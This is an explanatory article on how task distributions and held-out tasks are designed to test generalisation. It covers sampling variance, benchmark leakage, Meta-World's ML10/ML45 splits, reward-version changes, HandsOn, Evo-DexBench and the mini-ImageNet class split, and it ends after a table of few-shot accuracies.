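# Designing task distributions and held-out tests for generalisation to unseen tasks

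## Task distributions, held-out tasks and what counts as unseen

Generalisation to unseen tasks is the ability of a learned method to do well on problems that played no part in its development. Researchers claim it for robot controllers, image classifiers, learning algorithms and the safety training of language models. To check the claim, they usually hold out some tasks during development and score the finished method on them. These tasks are a sample from a population of problems too large to run in full, and much of the difficulty is in knowing which population they represent.

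Suppose developers train a robot policy, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, on 45 tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a carrot on a plate. If the policy then solves a 46th task, the developers learn that it can solve one task outside the training set. Whether they can expect it to solve a 47th depends on where the 46th came from, how closely it resembles the other 45, whether anyone looked at it while tuning the policy, and how much success varies from task to task.

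### Tasks and the roles they play

A task is one problem with its own inputs, goal and success measure. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a robot task as a triple of a distribution of starting scenes, an instruction in words, and a function that marks a finished attempt as success or failure. Because the starting scenes vary, one task covers many trials, with a carrot, for example, lying in a slightly different spot each time.

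A task distribution is the population of tasks, with their probabilities, from which training or test tasks are assumed to be drawn. The probabilities matter as much as the list of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks, on which an agent succeeds 20% and 80% of the time. If the first task makes up 75% of cases, the agent's overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If the two tasks were equally likely, it would be 50%.

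Developers can rarely write the task distribution down. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) defines its target score as expected performance over all tasks that a human can solve by sight alone, and approximates it with 19 hand-picked tasks. This is reasonable when each real-world vision task is expensive to collect, but how well the 19 tasks represent the population then depends on the judgement of the people who picked them.

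The method learns from the suite's training tasks. Developers use validation tasks to choose between versions of the method without training on them. Neither the method nor anyone tuning it has access to a held-out task until the final test. Validation and held-out tasks differ in how people use them, so a held-out task can become a validation task without anyone noticing. Suppose a team builds ten versions of its policy, each with a 20% chance of solving the 46th task in a single attempt, and reports the version that solves it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one version succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The reported success therefore gives almost no information about the policy, even though the team never trained on the task.

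Leakage occurs when information about held-out tasks reaches the method or its developers. Zhai and colleagues forbid pre-training on their evaluation tasks, even on the unlabelled images. They also warn that using a fixed set of tasks risks "meta-overfitting", in which methods gradually fit the benchmark itself.

The generalisation gap is the score on training tasks minus the score on held-out tasks. A policy that scores 0.90 on its 45 training tasks and 0.60 on held-out tasks has a gap of 0.30. The held-out tasks may be harder, in which case part of the gap would remain even if the policy had trained on them. A gap of zero also doesn't mean the policy performs well, since it could score 0.20 on both sets.

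### Grades of novelty

Tasks called "unseen" vary widely in how much they differ from the training tasks. Suppose the training tasks include "put carrot on plate", which is Gao and colleagues' running example, and "put knife in sink".

The mildest change is a new instance of a known task, such as the carrot starting at the far edge of the table. This is parametric variation, because a few coordinates describe the difference. Next comes a new combination of known parts, such as "put carrot in sink" when the policy has handled the object and the destination but never together. A new kind of task, such as "peel the carrot", requires a movement that no training task required. This is non-parametric variation, because no set of coordinates turns placing into peeling. Finally, a new domain changes the setting for all tasks. For example, a policy trained in simulation must put a real carrot on a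 real plate, or must do so with a different arm. A new domain can come with an old task, so it is both a further step and a separate direction of change.

Robot benchmarks often test generalisation in levels, but they define and order those levels differently. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes VIMA-Bench as progressing from new placements to new combinations of shape and texture (a red square, for a model trained on red objects and squares separately), then to new objects, then to new tasks. The benchmark in *Towards Generalizable Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation* (2024) also starts with new placements, using the same 16 tasks as in training. Next come 15 unseen tasks on rigid objects and 18 on articulated ones, such as things with doors or drawers. The top level tests combination, through long tasks that chain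 several learned actions. Combining two attributes of an object is evidently a different demand from combining two actions. RoboCombine, the benchmark in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026), isolates the combination of actions by training the policy on single skills only, then testing it on 19 ordered pairs of them, including the handover from one skill to the next, with 20 attempts per pair.

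The number of unseen tasks a developer can claim also depends on how they define a task. *Towards Generalizable Zero-Shot Manipulation via Translating Human Interaction Plans* (2023) treats each task as a combination of object category, particular object and skill. Under that definition, swapping one carrot for another creates a new task, and 12 skills with 30 objects make 360 tasks, whereas counting by skill alone gives 12.

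The grades describe how a task differs from training, and a policy may do worse on a small difference than on a large one. Gao and colleagues sort changes by whether they affect the camera image, the instruction or the required movement. For example, rewording an instruction as "Put the orange object on the plate" changes only the instruction. In more than 1,600 real-robot trials across 14 types of change, they found that open-source models often struggled with changes in wording and meaning, despite their pre-training on internet-scale language data.

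### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

An in-distribution test uses new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, while an out-of-distribution test uses tasks from a different one. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) makes this distinction for meta-learning, the study of methods that learn from many tasks how to learn a new one quickly.

In most of machine learning, the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" describe single examples rather than tasks. For a classifier trained on daylight photographs, a photograph taken at night is out-of-distribution. A test can be in-distribution in one sense and out-of-distribution in the other. In one of Setlur and colleagues' tests, each task is to recognise one person's handwriting, and a random split assigns 2,509 writers to training and 538 each to validation and testing. A test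 writer's letters may look like nothing in the training data, but the test is in-distribution because the same random process supplied all the writers. Conversely, a robot may face a familiar table, carrot and plate but receive a goal of a kind that its training distribution never produced. That task is out-of-distribution even though every image is ordinary.

Nor does "unseen" mean "out-of-distribution". Setlur and colleagues also built tasks from pairs of shoe attributes, drawing 1,000 training tasks and 25,000 test tasks from one distribution. Sixteen attribute pairs in the test tasks never appeared in training, simply because 1,000 draws had missed them, and the test remained in-distribution. By the same reasoning, if the robot's 46 tasks were random draws from a broad population of household chores, the 46th could be a wholly new kind of task and still belong to an in-distribution test.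 If the developers chose it because it looked different, the test is out-of-distribution. (Dividing image classes between training and test, a standard practice in image benchmarks, also creates a shift, as a later section explains.)

A good score on an in-distribution test supports a statistical estimate of performance on further tasks from that distribution. A good score on an out-of-distribution test supports, at best, an estimate for the distribution its tasks came from. Applying the result to a third distribution requires an argument that the tasks share structure, meaning skills, dynamics or causes of failure, and more trials cannot replace that argument.

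### Baxter's environment of related tasks

The standard formal model of this situation comes from Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. Ordinary learning theory has one task, represented by a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and asks how many examples a learner needs. Baxter places the learner in an environment, a set of possible tasks together with a distribution Q that governs which of them it is likely to meet. Sampling then happens in two stages:

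1. Draw n tasks P₁, …, Pₙ from Q.
2. Draw m examples from each of those tasks.

The learner uses the resulting n × m examples to choose a hypothesis space H, a set of candidate rules that should suit the whole environment. In character recognition, for instance, a step that removes small rotations from an image helps with every letter, so a space of rules that includes the step is a good choice for letters not yet met. Baxter scores a space by taking, for each task, the error of the best rule it contains, and averaging over Q:

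er_Q(H) = average over tasks P from Q of [ lowest error on P of any rule h in H ]

By the main theorem, if n and m are both large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error on the environment exceeds the error on the training sample by at most ε, whichever space the learner picked. Both numbers have to be large because the learner needs enough tasks to generalise to the environment and enough examples to generalise within each task. When the tasks share a set of features that a neural network can learn, the sufficient number of examples per task scales as a + b/n, where a is the number that suffices when the right features are already known and b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. As n rises, the number of examples per task falls towards a.

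The theorem's guarantee requires at least (256/ε²) × ln(8C/δ) tasks, where C measures how many distinguishable spaces the learner can choose from. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C at its minimum of 1, this is about 130,000 tasks. The bound is a sufficient condition for the worst case, and methods trained on far fewer tasks do transfer. In an experiment that Baxter cites, he and Bartlett learned a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others. But the guarantee doesn't cover a suite of 45 tasks, which is one reason to hold tasks out. A held-out test assesses only one finished method, whereas the theorem has to cover every method the learner might have chosen.

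Baxter warns that a low average error over the environment does not exclude very bad results on particular tasks, which matters for safety. It only limits how common they are. If the average error is 0.1, an error of 0.5 or more can still occur on as many as one task in five. All of the guarantees concern new draws from Q.

### How precisely n tasks measure the population

Two-stage sampling also determines how precise a test score can be. Let the method's true success rate on task i be pᵢ, and let testers run m independent trials on each of n tasks drawn at random. The mean score varies for two reasons. A different draw of tasks would have brought different values of pᵢ, and a different run of trials on the same tasks would have brought different luck. The two contributions add:

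variance of the mean score = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(n × m)

Here σ_b² is the between-task variance, the spread of the true success rates, and σ_w² is the within-task variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Extra trials shrink only the σ_w² term. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this form, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same split by treating test questions as draws from a larger, unseen population.

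Suppose a method's true success rates average 0.60 across the population, with a standard deviation of 0.35 between tasks. This spread is wide but not unusual for a policy that has mastered some tasks and fails at others. The within-task variance is then 0.60 − 0.60² − 0.35² = 0.1175. The table gives the half-width of a 95% interval, using Student's t-distribution because testers must estimate the spread from the same few tasks.

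| Held-out tasks (n) | Trials per task (m) | Total trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | ±0.61 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | ±0.45 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | ±0.44 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | ±0.43 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±0.14 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±0.10 |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | ±0.10 |

Five held-out tasks leave an uncertainty of about 0.43 in either direction, however long the robot runs. The gap of 0.30 in the earlier example would fall within that range. Fifty tasks reduce the uncertainty to 0.10. The single 46th task gives no interval, because one task contains no information about how tasks differ.

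Treating 5 × 100 trials as 500 independent observations is a common mistake. It gives an interval of ±0.04, about a tenth of the correct width. Miller warns against pooling answers in this way, though Mustahsan and colleagues print the pooled formula earlier in their paper, despite their own decomposition. The right interval depends on which mean one wants to estimate. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish the mean over the benchmark's own tasks from the mean over the population of tasks. More trials can make the estimate of the first as precise as one likes, but the second stays uncertain even when the success rate on every benchmark task is known exactly.

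The interval for five tasks is also rough. Around a mean of 0.60, it extends above 1, the maximum possible success rate. The usual normal multiplier of 1.96 would narrow it to ±0.31, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such normal approximations below a few hundred data points and finds that they also fail on clustered questions.

Clustering is the more serious problem for task suites. The formula assumes independent draws, but opening a drawer and closing the same drawer are hardly independent. Miller found that the standard errors for a reading test with several questions on each passage tripled once he allowed for the grouping. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents configure computer networks, differences between instances of the same task template made up a median of 56.7% of the variance in scores, including the agents' own randomness.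 Differences between templates and between subcategories together made up 37.5%. Adding more instances of the same templates would average out the first share but not the second. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, so even the wide intervals in the table understate the uncertainty for a hand-picked set.

The difference between two methods can be estimated more precisely than either method's success rate, because both face the same tasks and a task that is equally hard for both does not affect the difference. The remaining uncertainty from the choice of tasks arises because one method does better than the other on some tasks and worse on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) identifies this interaction as the component that disturbs rankings. In the worked example, with unlimited trials, five tasks give the difference to about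 ±0.19 if the two methods' success rates correlate at 0.9 across tasks. At a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty is back to ±0.43.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If the total number of trials n × m is fixed, the second term of the formula is fixed too, and only a larger n reduces the first. Testers should therefore run as many different tasks as they have and repeat trials only when the tasks run out. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 trials when the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks with 4 trials each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks with 40 each. The rule doesn't account for the work of building tasks. A new robot task needs objects, a scene and a success measure, while another trial of an existing task needs only a reset, which is probably why small suites with many repetitions remain common.

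Training budgets are different, because a learner must learn something from each task. In *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the total number of labelled images and varied how many went to each task. They used MAML, which searches for a starting point from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Accuracy on new tasks peaked at an intermediate allocation. At large budgets, the best allocation was about 7 images per class on CIFAR-FS and about 10 on mini-ImageNet, two standard image collections, and it stayed roughly constant as the budget grew. Beyond a certain point, additional data should therefore go into additional tasks. The curves were fairly flat near the peak, so a moderate error in the allocation lowers accuracy only a little. Hard tasks needed more data each when trained alone, but in a mixture of easy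 and hard tasks, giving the easy ones more data worked slightly better. Cioba and colleagues caution that other meta-learning methods may not behave the same way.

Holding out more tasks for testing also leaves fewer for training. A developer who trains on 45 of 50 tasks has only five left for testing, which gives a test result with an uncertainty of ±0.43. Training on 25 and testing on the other 25 would narrow that to about ±0.14, but the policy would have seen little more than half as many tasks.

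## Meta-World: fifty robot tasks with shared structure and five held out

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or pushing a puck, for testing whether practice on some tasks helps a robot learn others. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built it for two kinds of reinforcement learning method. In both, a policy improves by trial and error under a numerical reward. Multi-task methods train one policy on many tasks, tell it which task it faces, and measure its success on those same tasks. Meta-reinforcement learning methods train a policy on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few attempts, so testing them requires tasks left out of training. Meta-World's hardest test uses 45 tasks for training and holds out the other five.

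### Too narrow or too disparate

Before Meta-World, researchers often tested meta-reinforcement learning on a simulated robot that had to run at different speeds or in different directions, and counted each speed or direction as a task. A policy trained this way can adapt quickly to a new speed, but the tasks differ in only one or two numbers, so the training doesn't teach the robot a different skill such as opening a door. Yu and colleagues argue that a method can acquire new skills quickly only if its training distribution is broad enough to cover them.

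At the other extreme, multi-task researchers often trained on dozens of Atari games. The games differ in appearance, controls and objectives, and many methods suffered negative transfer, meaning learning one game made the policy worse at another. Such failures are hard to attribute to the method, because the games may share little that any method could use.

A test of transfer therefore needs tasks that share enough structure for a failure to be evidence against the method, and that vary enough for a success to be evidence that it can learn new skills.

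### One arm and fifty tasks

Every task uses the same simulated Sawyer arm at the same table. The policy outputs four numbers, three for the movement of the gripper and one for the force on its fingers. It observes 39 numbers, of which 18 give the gripper's current position and opening and the current position and orientation of up to two objects. Another 18 give the same measurements from the previous time step, and the last three give the goal position. If a task has only one object, or if the test hides the goal, the corresponding entries are zero.

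The tasks also share movements. Each requires some combination of reaching, pushing and grasping, although the objects have different shapes and joints. For example, a door turns on a hinge and a drawer slides, but the arm opens both by pushing or grasping a part that can move in only one way.

The rewards also share a structure. The reward for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere combines components for reaching, grasping and placing, and simpler tasks use a subset of these. Every reward runs from 0 to 10, where 10 means the policy has solved the task. The common scale matters because an algorithm learns about a task only through observations and rewards. If the reward for success were 1,000 in one task and 10 in another, training would favour the first, and two tasks that need the same movement could look unrelated. Yu and colleagues measure success separately from reward, usually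 by whether the object ends up within a few centimetres of its goal.

They also wanted each task to be solvable on its own. Otherwise, a policy that fails at ten tasks together might fail only because some of them are beyond current algorithms. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a re-examination of the benchmark, reports that PPO, a standard algorithm, reaches roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after 20 million steps of practice. On the remaining tasks (at most five), a failure could still reflect the difficulty of the task itself.

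The tasks are somewhat less varied than one might expect from a set of 50. Five tasks add a wall to another task in the set, and several others come in opposite pairs, such as opening and closing a window or locking and unlocking a door.

### Why the objects move

The 50 tasks, such as reaching for a puck and opening a window, differ from one another in non-parametric ways. Within each task, Yu and colleagues add parametric variation by changing the positions of the object and the goal. The task distributions in the earlier running benchmarks had only parametric variation.

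Varying the objects' positions makes memorisation harder. If the door always stood at the left of the table and the drawer always at the right, a policy could identify the task from the object's position and replay a fixed motion. It would score perfectly in training without learning how to work out what an unfamiliar task requires. When either object can stand anywhere, its position no longer identifies the task. The variation also makes tasks overlap. For some starting positions, closing a drawer and pushing a block look nearly the same, so practice at one can help with the other.

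Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. A meta-learner receives a little data from each new task and should use it to work out what the task requires. But if one fixed function can solve all the training tasks from their inputs alone, the learner can memorise that function and reach a low training error without using the data. It can then fail on a new task because it never learned to adapt. Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive when no single function can solve them all. Designers of image benchmarks often make tasks mutually exclusive by shuffling the class labels for every task, so that "class 1" means a dog in one task and a chair in the next. For problems where shuffling makes no sense, Yin and colleagues penalise the information stored in the network's weights, which pushes the learner to use the new task's data.

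Meta-World's tests of adaptation hide the goal position and the name of the task. Two tasks can then produce the same observation but require different movements, so the policy has to act to find out which task it faces. The observation still reveals when a task involves only one object, because zeros fill the place of the second. Yu and colleagues also warn that camera images could let the policy infer the task without having to act.

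### A formal condition for breadth

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, formalise when training tasks are broad enough. They assume that all tasks depend on the same features of the input and differ only in how they use them. The learner finds these features from the training tasks, so for a new task it only has to learn how to combine them, which takes far less data.

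Call the shortfall of a set of learned features on a task the extra error that remains even when the learner combines those features as well as possible. The training tasks are diverse, with constant ν, if every candidate set of features satisfies

largest shortfall on any new task ≤ (average shortfall on the training tasks) / ν

The full definition also allows a small additive error. A large ν means that features that work well in training must also work well on new tasks, and this guarantee disappears as ν approaches zero.

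A small linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three uncorrelated features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each with variance 1, and the correct output in every task is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose squares add up to 1. In 25 training tasks the correct output is z₁, and in another 25 it is z₂. A learner that has found z₁ and z₂ but has noise in place of z₃ has a training shortfall of zero. On a new task where the correct output is z₃, its shortfall is 1, the entire variance of the output. No positive ν satisfies the inequality, and adding a thousand training tasks built from z₁ and z₂ would not help.

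If two of the 50 tasks are replaced with tasks that require z₃, the same learner has a shortfall of 1 on those two and 0 on the other 48, an average of 0.04. Its shortfall on the new task is still 1, so ν is 0.04. (In the linear case, ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ, where w is a task's vector of weights.) An average training shortfall of 0.01 then guarantees only that the shortfall on a new task is at most 0.25. If the training tasks were divided equally among the three features, ν would be 1/3 and the bound would fall to 0.03.

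The running benchmark resembles the 50 tasks without z₃ because adding speeds gives more practice with the same few features. In Meta-World, the missing feature might be how an object moves on a hinge. Yu and colleagues say that an agent that has never experienced doors has little hope of quickly learning to open one.

Baxter's theorem, from the previous section, covers average performance over new tasks drawn at random from the training distribution. The diversity condition covers the worst new task that the shared features can produce, and it doesn't require the tasks to be random draws. But it offers no guarantee for a task that needs a fourth feature. Nobody knows the true features of Meta-World's 50 tasks, so nobody can calculate ν for them. The condition is more useful as a reason to check whether a training set leaves out some skill entirely than as proof that the set is broad enough.

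### Three levels of test

Yu and colleagues provide three tests of adaptation, ML1, ML10 and ML45. ML1 uses a single kind of task, either reaching, pushing, or picking up and placing. The policy trains on 50 random arrangements of object and goal, then adapts to 50 held-out arrangements. Much like the running benchmarks, ML1 tests parametric variation within the training distribution. ML10 trains the policy on ten kinds of task and ML45 on 45, and both test it on five kinds absent from training, again with varying positions.

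They compared three methods. MAML, described in the previous section, adapts by updating the network's weights. RL² uses a network with a memory that carries over from one attempt to the next, so the policy can adapt without changing its weights. PEARL compresses the experience from a new task into an estimate of what the task is and passes that estimate to the policy. The table gives their average success rates over ten random seeds, with the generalisation gap in percentage points. (The running text of the paper swaps the held-out ML10 scores of MAML and RL².)

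| Method | ML10 training | ML10 held-out | Gap | ML45 training | ML45 held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 12.8 | 40.7% | 39.9% | 0.8 |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 51.1 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 36.7 |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 10.2 | 14.5% | 22.0% | −7.5 |

On ML10, RL² learned most of the training tasks but was much less successful on the held-out ones. The gap between MAML's training and held-out success on ML45 is close to zero, mainly because it solved only 40.7% of its training tasks. PEARL did better on the held-out tasks than in training, presumably because those five were easier for it. Ranking the methods by this gap alone would put PEARL first on both tests, although it had the lowest held-out score on both.

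RL² leads MAML by 4.2 points on the held-out tasks of ML10 and trails it by 6.6 on those of ML45. Both differences are small relative to the uncertainty from having only five held-out tasks, so they don't show which method would do better on other manipulation tasks. The scores may also be somewhat optimistic, because Yu and colleagues report maximum success rates, apparently the highest that each run reached during training. If they picked the maximum separately for the held-out tasks, they used those tasks as validation tasks, to choose which version of the policy to report.

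Methods also struggled with the training tasks themselves. The multi-task tests tell the policy which task it faces and score it on the tasks it trained on. The best method reached 68.3% on ten tasks and 38.5% on all 50. A low score on held-out tasks may therefore mean that the method didn't learn the training tasks, that what it learned doesn't carry over, or both.

### Training tasks chosen to resemble the test

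Yu and colleagues write that they deliberately selected training tasks "with structural similarity to the test tasks", rather than splitting the 50 tasks at random. This was sensible because, with only ten training tasks, a random split could easily leave a held-out task unrelated to any of them, and then every method would fail on it because there would be nothing to transfer.

But the choice limits what a success can show. Although the policy never saw the held-out tasks, the people who designed the training set used what they knew about them. In deployment, nobody can ensure that the training set includes tasks closely related to one that nobody has anticipated. A score of 35.8% on ML10 therefore estimates success on new tasks when related ones have been deliberately included in training, and it probably overstates success on manipulation tasks in general. Failures are more informative,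 because a method that cannot transfer under these favourable conditions is unlikely to do so under worse ones.

The task selection also makes it unclear whether ML10 and ML45 are in-distribution or out-of-distribution tests. In their formal problem statement, Yu and colleagues assume that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, which would make both tests in-distribution. In *METTA*, which presents a new method with a trainable memory, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) describe them as out-of-distribution because the held-out families never appear in training. Neither label fits well, because the tasks were not random draws from a common population and the designers chose the training tasks for their resemblance to the test tasks.

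Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Evo-DexBench*, that the ML10 and ML45 splits don't specify how each held-out task relates to the training tasks or let researchers adjust that relationship. If a policy succeeds on a held-out task, researchers cannot tell which shared skill was responsible.

### One name, two sets of rewards

McLean and colleagues found that Meta-World had undergone a number of undocumented changes after its release, including a new set of reward functions that overwrote the originals. For the pick-and-place task, the old reward started slightly below zero and rose to about 1,200 on success, while the new one runs from 0 to 10. The scores in the table above come from a later revision of the paper by Yu and colleagues, which uses the new rewards. Yu and colleagues define a task partly by its reward function, so by their definition all 50 tasks are now different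 tasks with the same names.

Researchers kept comparing scores across the two versions. McLean and colleagues re-ran three multi-task methods from a comparison published in 2024 under both sets of rewards. The methods, Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE, are network designs that differ in how tasks share parts of the network. The table shows their success rates, in per cent, on the multi-task test with ten tasks.

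| Method | Published in 2024 | Re-run, old rewards | Re-run, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

When both methods use the new rewards, Soft Modularization beats MOORE by 1.7 points. In the published comparison, MOORE led by 16.9 points, but its score came from the new rewards and Soft Modularization's came from the old ones.

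PaCo's published 85.4 is far from both re-runs, so the reward version cannot explain all of the discrepancy. An appendix by McLean and colleagues lists 71.6 as the score in PaCo's original paper, which is close to their own 73.6. The 2024 comparison therefore seems to list a score for PaCo that its inventors never reported. McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers run competing methods themselves rather than copy old numbers, and state the benchmark version they used. Their release keeps both sets of rewards as explicit options.

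These tests used training tasks, but the choice of rewards also affected held-out scores. MAML performed about equally well on ML10 and ML45 with either set of rewards. RL² did much worse with the old rewards, probably because it receives the raw reward as an input and the large values made training harder. A researcher comparing the two methods under the old rewards could have mistaken a problem with reward scale for a failure to generalise.

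Papers also differ in what the policy observes. Najar and colleagues report success rates above 50% on the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45, well above the scores of Yu and colleagues. But they include the goal coordinates in the observation, whereas the standard version of these tests replaces them with zeros, so the policy must find the goal by trial and error. Their improvement over the older scores therefore reflects both a better method and an easier test. Their comparison with other methods under the same protocol is unaffected.

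### HandsOn: sixteen held-out tasks sorted by what changed

Two robot benchmarks from 2026 specify how their held-out tasks differ from training. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) simulates a pair of arms with five-fingered hands. Policies learn 50 tasks from human demonstrations, and the 16 held-out tasks have none. Seven of the 16 apply a known skill to a new object or a new relation between objects, such as passing a glue stick after training on passing a block. Six combine known skills, such as opening a laptop and then clicking a mouse. Three involve soft objects such as a towel, whereas the demonstrations include only rigid or jointed ones.

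Luo and colleagues trained eight multi-task policies, all large models pre-trained on other data. On the 50 training tasks, with 100 fresh trials each, the best policy succeeded 29.1% of the time. The uncertainty in that figure comes mostly from the choice of tasks. The 95% interval runs from 28.0% to 30.1% if only the trials vary, and from 22.8% to 36.0% if the tasks vary too.

No trained policy reached a 1% success rate overall on the 16 held-out tasks. The best result for any of the three kinds of change was 1.4%, for new objects and relations, and no policy completed a task with a soft object. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without training it on the benchmark. It chose hand positions and finger angles directly and succeeded in three of 160 trials, or 1.9%. This score is not directly comparable with the trained policies' scores because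 GPT-6 Astra had different inputs and a limit on the number of model calls.

Success rates are too close to zero to tell from the labels which kind of change is hardest, although human operators confirmed that every task is feasible. Records of where each attempt failed are more informative. In the block-passing task, individual policies picked up the block in 40% to 88% of trials. With the glue stick, a new object, they almost always failed at this first step, picking it up in only 5 of 400 trials combined.

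The policies failed the combined tasks more often than their success rates on the separate steps would predict. OpenWAM, the best policy on the training tasks, moved and clicked the mouse successfully in 44% of trials and ended 67% with the laptop open at the requested angle. If the two steps were independent, it would complete both in about 29% of trials, but it never completed any of the six combinations. Together, the eight policies got as far as opening the laptop in 146 trials. They never went on to bring the mouse onto its pad, and in 111 of these trials they pushed the laptop's display out of position again. Practising the skills separately had apparently not taught the policies to avoid undoing a finished step.

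Luo and colleagues also found a failure similar to the one Yin and colleagues describe. In a task with two balls, they changed which ball the instruction named and measured how far the policy's planned hand position moved. For π0.5, one of the stronger policies, it moved 14.8 cm, compared with 7.0 cm between two samples with the same instruction. For another policy, LingBot-VLA, the figures were 8.5 cm and 8.1 cm, so the name of the ball had almost no effect. LingBot-VLA placed a cup on a plate in 61% of trials but succeeded in at most 22% on three tasks where it had to select the right object. It may have memorised particular scenes, though the layout of the objects gave almost no clue to which ball the instruction named.

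The result for soft objects cannot isolate the effect of softness, because a towel also differs from a block in its shape and in the goal of the task. Luo and colleagues note that a task left out of their demonstrations may still have appeared in a model's earlier pre-training.

### Evo-DexBench: one new task in each family

Cheng and colleagues control the relationship between training and test tasks more directly. They group 30 tasks into six families by the interaction each requires, such as pressing a button or turning a knob. Each family has four source tasks with 50 demonstrations each and one target task with eight. Because the policies train on a few examples of every target task, this tests learning from little data rather than generalisation to unseen tasks.

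The best policy overall, π0.5, succeeded in 24.4% of trials across all 30 tasks, and no policy averaged more than 15% on the six targets. Unlike the Meta-World scores, the design also allows a comparison between a policy trained on the source tasks plus the eight target demonstrations and one trained on the eight demonstrations alone. For π0.5, the source tasks raised average success on the targets from 8.1% to 12.3%. On five of the six targets, training on the source tasks plus eight demonstrations was equivalent to training on somewhere between 16 and 32 demonstrations alone.

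Cheng and colleagues tested whether shared structure was responsible by swapping in source tasks from other families. The table shows three policies' success rates on one target task, turning a dishwasher knob. The first column is calculated from the changes they report.

| Policy | Target demonstrations only | With knob-turning tasks | With button tasks | With open-and-move tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
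| π0.5 | 36% | 46% | 40% | 32% |
| DP-T | 28% | 43% | 27% | 41% |
| KineDex | 42% | 55% | 39% | 51% |

The matching family helped most in all three cases, which gives some support to the idea that policies reuse a specific shared skill. But for DP-T and KineDex, tasks that involve opening something and moving an object came within two and four points of the matching family. Each score rests on 100 trials, so differences that small could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues' families may not match the structure that the policies use.

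The order of training also mattered. When π0.5 trained fully on the source tasks before training on the eight knob demonstrations, its success rate was 8%, compared with 36% for the demonstrations alone and 46% for both together. Sequential and joint training used the same source tasks, so a method can fail to benefit from related tasks even when they contain something useful. Each family also has only one target, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of the family from the difficulty of that target. One policy, DP-C, scored 67% on the dishwasher knob but averaged 42% on the four source tasks in the same family, although it had more than six times as many demonstrations of each source task.

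## Image and language benchmarks: how the split decides which method wins

Meta-World's designers split its 50 tasks by hand. Image benchmarks can generate millions of tasks from one collection of labelled photographs, so their designers usually split them by a rule. Changing the rule affects the scores and can also change how the methods rank.

### Random classes, non-random tasks

In each few-shot image classification task, a model must tell several classes apart after seeing a few labelled examples of each. In a five-way, five-shot task, it might see five labelled photographs each of dogs, chairs and three other classes, then have to label new photographs from the same five classes. The widely used benchmark mini-ImageNet has 100 classes, which its designers split at random into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

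The 64 training classes yield 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60, or about 9.1 × 10⁸, five-way tasks if each ordering of the labels counts separately. The 20 test classes yield another 1.9 million, none of which shares a class with any training task.

Setlur and colleagues argue that the training and test tasks in mini-ImageNet come from different distributions, even though the classes were split at random, because the unit of sampling in meta-learning is the task, not the class. If training tasks were drawn at random from all 100 classes, only about 10% would contain only classes from the 64 used for training, and the chance of ten such tasks in a row is about one in nine billion. Methods usually train on more than a thousand tasks. The conclusion is the same if the 100 classes stand for a far larger population, because a thousand random tasks would then cover many more than 64 classes.

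Different methods do best on the two kinds of test. Setlur and colleagues compared four methods on mini-ImageNet and on the two in-distribution tests from the first section, FEMNIST (one writer's handwriting per task) and Zappos (one pair of shoe attributes per task). Prototypical Networks average the features of each class's examples and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. The two MetaOptNet methods fit a small classifier to the features for each task, one using ridge regression and the other a support vector machine (SVM). The fourth method is an approximation of MAML that needs less computation, but it cannot handle FEMNIST's varying number of classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

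| Method | FEMNIST | Zappos, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, 50 training tasks | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 94.7 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge | 94.7 | 85.6 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| MetaOptNet, SVM | 94.2 | 85.1 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.1 | 69.9 | 76.0 |

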